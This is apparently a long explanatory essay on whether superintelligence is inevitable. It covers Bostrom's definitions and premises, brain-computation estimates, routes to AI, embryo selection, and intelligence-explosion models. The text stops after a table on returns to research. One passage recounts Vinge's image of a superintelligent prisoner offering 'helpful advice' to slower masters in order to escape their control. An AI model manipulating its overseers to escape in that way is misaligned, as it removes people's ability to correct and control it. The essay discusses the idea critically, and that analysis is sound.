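# Is superintelligence inevitable, and what would be left for human thought?

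## What do "superintelligence" and "inevitable" mean here?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that would be much smarter than any human in nearly every field. Writers have speculated about such machines since the nineteenth century, and since the 1990s philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued over whether they will arrive, when, and what would follow. Some writers call their arrival inevitable. If those writers are right, human reasoning will at some point stop producing most new knowledge and settling most important decisions.

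### What counts as a superintelligence

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted wisdom and social skills among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that proved theorems better than every mathematician but could not tell when a colleague was upset would fall short. Bostrom left open whether the intellect would be conscious and what it would run on, which could be one computer, a network of them, or even cultured brain tissue.

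*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) explains why several existing things that might seem superintelligent do not qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was smart in only one narrow domain. Bostrom added that even at chess it was not vastly better than the best humans. That second objection no longer applies to chess programs, since no grandmaster can now compete with them, but they still can only play chess.

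Companies and the scientific community fail for a different reason. They manage intellectual feats that no individual could, but Bostrom did not think their parts were integrated enough to form a single intellect, and they do many things worse than one person. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. The researcher Katja Grace gave a more everyday example in *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online group reading Bostrom's later book on the subject. When someone steals chewing gum from a big shop, the company reacts no faster than the employee on the spot. Any cleverness the organisation brings to the theft had to go into its procedures months or years earlier.

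Human-level AI is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can. The two are easy to confuse, partly because much of the public debate concerns "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) use that term for AI that equals or exceeds people over a range of tasks, and they say they have no very precise definition in mind. Their usage covers both a machine as able as a competent adult and one far more able than any scientist who ever lived. Bostrom expected AI to progress quickly from the first to the second, but that is an empirical claim that needs its own argument.

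Superhuman skill in a single field differs from both human-level AI and general superintelligence. A program can be unbeatable at ten different games and still be far from human-level AI, which need not be the best at anything. Bostrom accepted the term "domain-specific" superintelligence, but distinguished such systems from a general superintelligence because he thought a general one would be capable of initiative and of making its own plans.

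In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms that general superintelligence could take. Grace loosely compared them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which the study notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote, is a software copy of a human brain. Running ten thousand times faster than the original, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over nine hundred years.)
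- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything existing now, across many general domains. It suits work that divides into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- **Quality superintelligence** can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison is with the difference between humans and other animals.

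Bostrom includes a collective form of superintelligence but does not count companies as superintelligent, which seems inconsistent. *Are corporations superintelligent*, from AISafety.info, explains the difference as one of degree: corporations are strong examples of collective intelligence, but Bostrom reserved "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. It is not obvious where the line falls. A very large team of AI copies that shared memories and pooled results within seconds might cross it, even if no copy were brighter than a good graduate student.

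Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind that only thinks fast "weakly" superhuman. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at enormous speed, whose thoughts over a thousand years might never add up to one human insight. The difference affects what people could still do for themselves. Given enough time, a person could probably follow the reasoning of a fast but otherwise human mind, but might not be able to follow that of a mind of higher quality.

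Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the others, so they would all be able to do the same things in the long run, though not in the short run. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

### Where the idea came from

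In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by the young Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that clocks had shrunk into watches much as large early animals had given way to smaller, better organised ones, and that people selected machines for their usefulness as nature selected plants and animals. Engineers were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day serve them as intellect had served humans. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be good masters, since they would need humans to feed and repair them. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant this, but the idea that humanity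 might build its own replacement has circulated ever since.

Butler lacked a reason to believe that a machine could think. Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, offered one in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk on BBC radio in May 1951. He started from the fact that a digital computer can imitate any other machine that takes in data and prints out results, provided it has the right program and enough storage and speed. If the brain is a machine of that sort, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that the brain's behaviour would have to be predictable by calculation, which some physicists doubted, and that the computer would have to be perhaps a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Nor did anyone know how to write the program. He still thought that someone would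 probably find it, and that the danger of machines overtaking people was "remote but not astronomically remote".

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

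Vinge named the event in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes under *Singularity*. He wrote that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that history would then reach a singularity, a point past which nobody could foresee anything. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same word decades earlier for technical progress too fast to follow. Vinge used it more narrowly, for a future that becomes unpredictable because something smarter than people is driving it. In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected competition between people to bring it about whatever governments did.

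### The two roles of a main thinker

Turing said in his talk that if machines came to think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if we could keep control of them by cutting their electricity when it mattered. In that scenario, machines have taken over one of the main thinker's two roles, producing new knowledge, while humans still hold the other, deciding what happens.

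People can also give up decisions to machines without superintelligence, simply by getting into the habit of deferring to them. A bank that lets a scoring formula settle its loan applications has handed those decisions to something that discovers and understands nothing. Butler saw a version of this in 1863, when he complained that more people every day were bound to serve machines that plainly could not think.

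Producing most of the world's new knowledge might not require superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense either, since a machine could do it with poor social skills and no more wisdom than the people around it.

Good and Vinge disagreed about whether people could stay in control of a machine more intelligent than they are. Good's proviso about docility assumes that they could, at least if the machine is built well. Vinge thought this hopeless. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. This example assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. Bostrom denied that such a wish follows from intelligence.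 He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel. What such a machine would do depends on the motives its designers manage to give it.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call superintelligence inevitable may be making any of four claims, and they often slide between them:

1. Superintelligence is possible in principle.
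2. Research will reach it if research continues.
3. It will come soon, within years or a few decades.
4. Nobody can stop it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Whether a machine could think is a question for physics, computer science and the philosophy of mind, while whether anyone could stop the work is largely a political question. A person can also accept one claim and reject the next.

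The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking can usefully be understood as a form of computation, which allows for a thinking machine in principle. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) they say they have proved that creating a system with human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the task that no realistic amount would be enough. If they are right, research of the present kind could go on indefinitely without producing such a system.

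Someone can think superintelligence is likely and still have little idea when it will arrive. Bostrom's 1998 paper set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, and argued that economic and military demand would keep the research going. Ten years later, he added a postscript to correct a misreading, explaining that he had outlined a case for that date without denying that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

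Someone can expect superintelligence soon without thinking it unstoppable. People who campaign for a ban because they believe the machines are nearly here must also believe they can be stopped, or there would be no point in campaigning. Butler drew the same distinction on a longer timescale. He called the supremacy of the machines "simply a question of time", something no philosophical mind could doubt, and in the next paragraph urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately. If people objected that this was no longer possible, he wrote, their objection proved that their servitude had already begun.

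Vinge held all four claims, and went from the first to the last in a single sentence: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He accepted that the Singularity might never happen. For instance, if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But he did not accept that people might find the Singularity possible and choose not to build it.

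Fisher and Severini call Vinge's position "strong transformationalism" and contrast it with a "weak" kind, which they find in Bostrom, that treats a transformation by AI as likely but not certain. They also point out that the strong view tends to reinforce itself. A company or government convinced that superintelligence is coming regardless has every reason to try to be first, and its hurry gives its rivals a reason to hurry too, which may make the race harder to stop.

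## How does Bostrom argue that superintelligence is likely?

Bostrom set out his case in three papers, written between 1997 and 2009, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He never listed his premises in one place. The critical essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that the book is often vague about what it is arguing for, and its author had to reconstruct the argument before answering it. The part that concerns likelihood comes down to five premises:

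1. Human brains exist, so a physical system can have general intelligence.
2. Computers will become powerful enough to do what a brain does.
3. Researchers will find the software by at least one route.
4. Human-level AI will lead on to superintelligence.
5. People will want such machines enough to build them.

If all five premises are true and research continues, someone will eventually build a superintelligence. The premises give no date. Bostrom based his dates on separate guesses about the pace of hardware and neuroscience, so a missed date does not by itself refute the argument.

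### Brains show that intelligence is possible

Bostrom (2000) wrote in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that we know the software problem has a solution because humans already have human-level intelligence. A brain is a physical object, and evolution produced it without any understanding. If one arrangement of matter can think, engineers may be able to make another that does.

Bostrom's argument assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever matters in a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that high-level thought depends on quantum states inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in cells. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom called this implausible and assumed it was false.

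Brains are weaker evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another of Katja Grace's chapter summaries, quotes Bostrom's warning against inferring from intelligent life on Earth that evolution was likely to produce it. Anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where intelligent life evolved, even if it failed to evolve on a trillion others. So the existence of brains does not answer the intractability argument of van Rooij, Guest and colleagues.

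### The hardware estimate

To estimate how much computing a brain does, Bostrom counted its signals. He took a brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. A signal crosses each synapse about 100 times a second, and he supposed that it carries 5 bits of information. Multiplying these gives

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

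which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because brains seem to be very redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴ operations a second, by starting from the retina. Engineers already knew how to make a computer detect edges in an image, which is part of what the retina does. Moravec worked out how much computing the retina's job takes and scaled that up to the whole brain. Bostrom explained the thousandfold gap as the difference between simulating every neuron separately and replacing blocks of a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same work.

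Bostrom assumed that computer speed would double every 12 to 18 months. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching Moravec's figure from there takes a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. Reaching 10¹⁷ takes about sixteen doublings. Using the unrounded figure instead gives a little over seventeen, which fits Bostrom's published dates better.

| Estimate of the brain (operations a second) | Doublings from 1997 | Bostrom's forecast | What happened |
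|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | about 6 | 2004 to 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ (every neuron simulated) | 16 to 17 | 2015 to 2024 | The Summit supercomputer in Tennessee passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 |

Both forecasts were right, at least for the world's best supercomputers, though Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to machines of that size. The forecasts also did not depend much on an exact estimate of the brain's computing power, since a tenfold error moves the date by only three to five years when computing power grows exponentially. In a 2005 postscript, he reported on Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate neurons in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, two hundred times his upper figure, but at the same rate of growth this adds only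 about eight to twelve years.

Bostrom also used the hardware figures to explain why AI disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, so they were stuck with machines that performed about a million operations a second, roughly the power of an insect's brain by Moravec's reckoning. The explanation is reasonable, but it stopped applying as hardware improved. In March 2008, more than two years after a supercomputer had passed the lower estimate of the human brain's power, Bostrom wrote that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. If Moravec's figure was right, the main thing missing by then was software.

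### Finding the software

In 1998 Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. He thought researchers would find out which learning rules the brain uses and what structure it starts with, build both into a computer, and let the system learn from cameras, microphones and human teachers. He later compared the resulting system to a toddler, which would still need an education. As "a wild guess", he said neuroscientists would know enough about the brain in about fifteen years, which meant 2012. He had little hope for projects like CYC, in which a team had spent over a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb.

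Bostrom saw one serious threat to this plan. If every human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, engineers would have to copy a huge number of them. But experiments suggested that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is quite flexible. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it began responding to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species, and humans split from their ape-like ancestors too recently for evolution to have added much detailed content. Bostrom concluded that a few learning rules and plenty of experience might account for most human abilities.

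Neuroscience did not supply a recipe by 2012. Today's leading AI systems learn by backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In 1998, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation was biologically unrealistic and worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He was right that systems that learn would overtake systems that people fill with facts by hand, but wrong about where the learning method would come from. This mistake barely weakens the premise, which requires only that some route work.

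By 2014 Bostrom was no longer relying on a single route. Grace's notes on the book, in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, and *SRG 4*, cover five:

- Researchers could write or train an artificial intelligence, with or without ideas borrowed from the brain. They could even try to rerun evolution inside a computer, though Bostrom's rough calculation put the cost out of reach for about a century. A reader of Grace's summary thought this might be far too pessimistic, partly because a programmer could judge a simulated creature in an hour instead of waiting for it to live out its life.
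- They could copy a particular human brain. This is whole brain emulation, which involves slicing and scanning a preserved brain, turning the images into a map of its connections, and running the result on a computer. It needs better microscopes and computers but no new theory of the mind, and Bostrom thought it might be possible very roughly by the middle of the century. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that a working copy would have to include individual molecules, which he considers infeasible.
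- Parents and doctors could use genetic selection to produce more intelligent people.
- Surgeons could connect brains to computers. Bostrom thought this unlikely to produce superintelligence. The health risks are substantial, eyes and ears are already hard to beat as ways of getting information in, and the brain would still have to process whatever arrived. Nor could one brain simply download knowledge from another, since each represents concepts in its own way.
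- People could organise themselves into networks that are much more capable than today's, with better communication and fewer bureaucratic failures. Bostrom considered the internet a candidate.

Bostrom took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that at least one would succeed. A commenter on *SRG 4* replied that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". Suppose three routes each have an even chance of working. If they are fully independent, the chance that at least one works is seven in eight, but if all three depend on the same unsolved problem, it is still one in two. The truth is probably somewhere in between. AI and brain emulation both need powerful computers and benefit from neuroscience, and Bostrom expected work on emulation to spill over into brain-inspired AI before emulation itself succeeded, as he wrote in Live Science's *5 Ways the Superintelligence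 Revolution Might Happen* around the time of the book. Having several routes gives some protection against a technical dead end, but much less against a nuclear war or a worldwide ban, either of which could close all of them.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's simplest reason for expecting machines to surpass people is that faster hardware could be enough, without new ideas in software. If computers double in speed every two years, an AI that thinks as fast as a person will think 128 times as fast fourteen years later, which would already be speed superintelligence. He also points out that people can copy software. A human expert takes decades to train, and that training is lost when the expert dies, whereas every later machine could start with the skills of the best earlier one.

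The 2014 book adds a longer list of advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. So anything a brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain has to make up for this by doing many things at once, which a computer can also do while running far more steps in sequence.

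Nerve signals are slow as well, travelling at 120 metres a second or less, against 300 million for light. Bostrom calculated that a brain has to fit into roughly a tenth of a cubic metre if any two parts of it are to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second. An electronic system under the same time limit could be as big as a dwarf planet. Human brains are also confined to a skull, tire after a few hours, and can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory.

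On the software side, researchers could edit a digital mind and see what happened, which is hard to do with living tissue. A billion copies of a program could pool what they had learned every hour, and if they shared a goal, they would not waste effort on conflicting aims. A machine could also have dedicated circuits for programming or engineering. People have them for vision, which is why they find seeing easier than geometry, although seeing takes far more computation.

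These comparisons make a good case that the human brain is nowhere near the limit of what is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence that a human-level machine would go on to far surpass human intelligence. A faster processor helps only if someone knows what to run on it, and Bostrom acknowledged in 2000 that AI research might reach diminishing returns once researchers had made the easy improvements. He saw no clear way to predict whether it would. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that machines might hit a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity that also limits people. Bengio suggested this could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent.

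*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a different objection, that Bostrom changes what he means by "intelligence" partway through his argument. He means a collection of abilities when he says that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at building AI, but a single quantity, like a score, when he says that its intelligence would then keep growing. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, improving some of them need not improve the rest. A commenter replied that a machine could work on several skills at once. The objection weakens Bostrom's case for a sudden takeoff, for which he wrote an equation, more than it weakens the claim that machines would eventually get ahead, because researchers could improve the skills one by one and still build a machine better than people at all of them.

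### Why enhanced people would not keep up

One response to the worry that machines will overtake people is to make people more intelligent. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought that genetic technology might one day produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but he did not think this would keep people ahead of machines.

The most concrete numbers come from work on embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilisation would produce several embryos, a laboratory would read their genomes, and a doctor would implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points compared with choosing at random, a figure reproduced in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).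 They expected the effects over the next fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic.

Shulman and Bostrom reached the figure by assuming that the IQs of a couple's possible children would be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 11.5 points. The gains shrink quickly as the number of embryos grows. The highest of a hundred draws is on average only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so ten times as many embryos would add only about seven points.

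Later estimates are lower because nobody can predict intelligence from a genome that accurately. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points, and treats this as an upper bound for the usual kind of genetic predictor. *How to Make Superbabies* also gives 6 points for ten embryos, with 10.5 for a hundred and only 11.5 for two hundred.

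Repeating the selection could achieve much more. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs in six months or less, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. Many generations of selection would then fit into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom noted that the process would need a large pool of donors to avoid inbreeding, and that the children would be less closely related to their parents, which might put people off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) that this might be the only way, apart from brain emulation, to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of AI turning out well, though it could not tell whether the odds would improve or worsen.

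Even the most successful enhancement programme would have to wait for its children to grow up. In the twenty years that takes, computers that doubled in speed every two years would become a thousand times faster. Bostrom's own reasons for expecting machines to overtake us were more general. He wrote in Live Science that the limits of machine computing lie far beyond those of any brain, and that cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science, so enhancement would make machines overtake us sooner. He still favoured enhancement because he wanted more competent people to be in charge when that happened.

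### Whether people would want to build it

In 1998 Bostrom predicted "pretty confidently" that people would choose to develop superintelligence once they could. He argued that every step toward it would bring profits, better medicines, relief from dull or dangerous work, or military advantages. He also saw no "natural stopping point" at which opponents could plausibly say that research had gone far enough, because each slightly better program looks much like the one before it.

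Bostrom was more cautious about whether development would continue past human-level AI. He thought demand would easily overpower resistance up to that level, but beyond it people might see superintelligence as a threat to their supremacy or survival, and strong political forces might oppose it. He thought development would continue if policymakers could be sure the machines were harmless, and probably even if they could not, either because people did not mind being gradually displaced or because profit, curiosity and ideology would prevent an effective ban.

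The first half of this has held up well, since companies have invested heavily in every improvement so far. The second half is a political forecast, and Bostrom gave little evidence for it. He did not discuss a single past attempt to restrict a technology. The lack of a natural stopping point also doesn't rule out setting one. Countries set a legal alcohol limit for drivers, even though there is no natural point at which a driver has had too much to drink.

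### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave a more general form of the argument that does not depend on forecasts about neuroscience or chips. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions may change the order in which capabilities arrive, but he argues that neglected ones will arrive eventually, either because researchers stumble on an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

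He gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continues. For superintelligence, the first would mean that the software is too hard to find, and the second could describe a lasting ban on one kind of AI while the rest of science continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop, for example because of a catastrophe.

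The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, and Bostrom noted that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. A civilisation might know how to build a superintelligence and never build one. The conclusion that someone will build one therefore also depends on the premise about demand.

He then asked what could happen to humanity in the long run, and sorted the possibilities into four families:

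- **Extinction.** Humanity dies out. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% over five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom noted that people who consider the risk serious may be more likely to write books about it.
- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilisation falls and recovers over and over again. This would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced society but never strong enough to kill everyone, and Bostrom did not expect such a balance to last.
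- **Plateau.** Technology levels off, either around its present level or somewhat above it, before it fundamentally changes human life.
- **Posthumanity.** Technology or economic growth changes the human condition radically. Superintelligence is one way this could come about, along with very long lives and copied minds.

Most people who doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive, but do not expect a disaster, are predicting a plateau. Bostrom considered three possible explanations for one. He found no law of physics that would prevent a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would explain a delay, but it would explain a permanent halt only if no relevant technology, including AI and biotechnology, could be developed in manageable steps. Humanity might also decide to stop, but every country and underground group would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. If enforcement relied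 on worldwide surveillance or mind control, those measures might themselves change human life enough to count as posthuman.

The argument makes a permanent plateau look unlikely, but it is little help in predicting the next hundred years. If civilisation has a small but steady chance each century of leaving its present range, upwards or downwards, it almost certainly will over enough centuries. Yet even a ban that eventually failed would be a great success for everyone alive during it if it lasted three hundred years.

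### How strong a conclusion the premises support

Bostrom's conclusions were more modest than his reputation might suggest. In 2000 he wrote that there was "no warrant for dismissing" the possibility of greater-than-human machine intelligence within fifty years, and in 2008 he put the chance of its arrival by 2033 at less than 50%. In a passage that Brundage quotes, the book gives human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and says that superintelligence may follow fairly soon. Bostrom based this partly on surveys of AI researchers, who typically gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. He acknowledged the limits of such forecasts and used them mainly to argue that the subject deserved a closer look.

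Bostrom's strongest statement is in Live Science, where he said that human-level machine intelligence is "very likely" if scientific and technological progress continues, with superintelligence shortly afterwards. He added that this was not certain and that he had no strong opinion about when it would happen.

Whether the five premises justify "very likely" depends on how sure one is of each. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion has a 59% chance. Raising that to 90% would require about 98% confidence in each premise. The premises about the possibility of intelligence and the growth of hardware may deserve that much confidence, and having several possible routes makes the software premise more plausible. It is harder to be 98% sure that progress will not stall near human level, or that people will keep building once they believe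 the next machine could threaten them.

Bostrom's weaker conclusion from 2000, that superintelligence is a serious possibility, requires only that none of the premises is very improbable. An opponent would have to find one that almost certainly fails.

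## Would machines that match people go on to far surpass them?

Bostrom's fourth premise, that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, machines pull ahead because engineers keep giving them faster chips and running more copies. In the strong version, machines take over the work of improving AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a feedback process called an intelligence explosion. Machines might take decades to pull far ahead under the weak version, whereas an explosion could be over in months.

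### Good's loop and Chalmers's three steps

I. J. Good's point that machines could take over the design of machines is a reason to expect a feedback loop, but it doesn't show how strong the loop would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Then no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first, even though the improvements never stop.

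In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in steps:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers added the condition "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that would stop an otherwise expected development, such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed. He therefore concludes that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

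Chalmers supported the second step by pointing to how people are likely to build AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, the improved method should soon produce something more intelligent. Engineers can, for example, train a larger network or train it on better data. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't keep refining the process to get ever cleverer children.

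The third step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains never shrink. As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

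In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) made two objections to this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. It also equates intelligence with design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both objections are fair and leave the thesis with little support, although it could still hold for long enough to matter.

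### Why faster chips and more copies might be enough

The weak version doesn't need the proportionality thesis. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has trained a system can immediately run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of systems of that time, and many millions within a few years.

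The first machines to match human experts may need a lot of computation. If a machine has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expected this requirement to fall quickly as the software improved.

Having more copies of a machine is different from having a better machine. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a crude language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. Copies of a machine as able as a good scientist would be far more useful and could add up to collective superintelligence, but they might never reach the quality superintelligence that Bostrom described.

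Thorstad's main objection to relying on hardware is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly.

How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure ability. In chess, a fixed gap in Elo rating always means the same odds. A player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains a steady number of Elo points with each doubling of computing power will pass the world champion and keep improving until the champion has no realistic chance. Chess programs did this, far surpassing people through steady gains alone.

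Thorstad's argument is stronger against anyone who treats computing power as a measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the strong version into an equation:

rate of gain in intelligence = effort applied ÷ recalcitrance

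The effort is design work, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make a system more intelligent by a given amount. Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities, as Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, so the equation can't produce a forecast by itself. It does clarify what people disagree about.

Once a machine does its own research, the research effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by the same amount. Growth then becomes hyperbolic and would reach infinity on a definite date. In Bostrom's example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months,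 passes a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Benthall worked out what happens if recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, because the system finds the easy improvements first. The extra effort and the extra difficulty eventually cancel out, so intelligence grows by about the same amount every year and there is no explosion.

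People can easily mistake a period of fast growth for a lasting hyperbolic trend. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing hyperbolically. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Returns to research

Researchers now usually describe the strength of the feedback loop by the returns to research, or r. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort on it to date doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful thinking a fixed stock of computers can do.

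Suppose AI systems do all the research and nobody adds any hardware. Each doubling of efficiency requires the accumulated research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research a month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

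If the first doubling takes 12 months, three values of r give very different futures:

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 3 years 4 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

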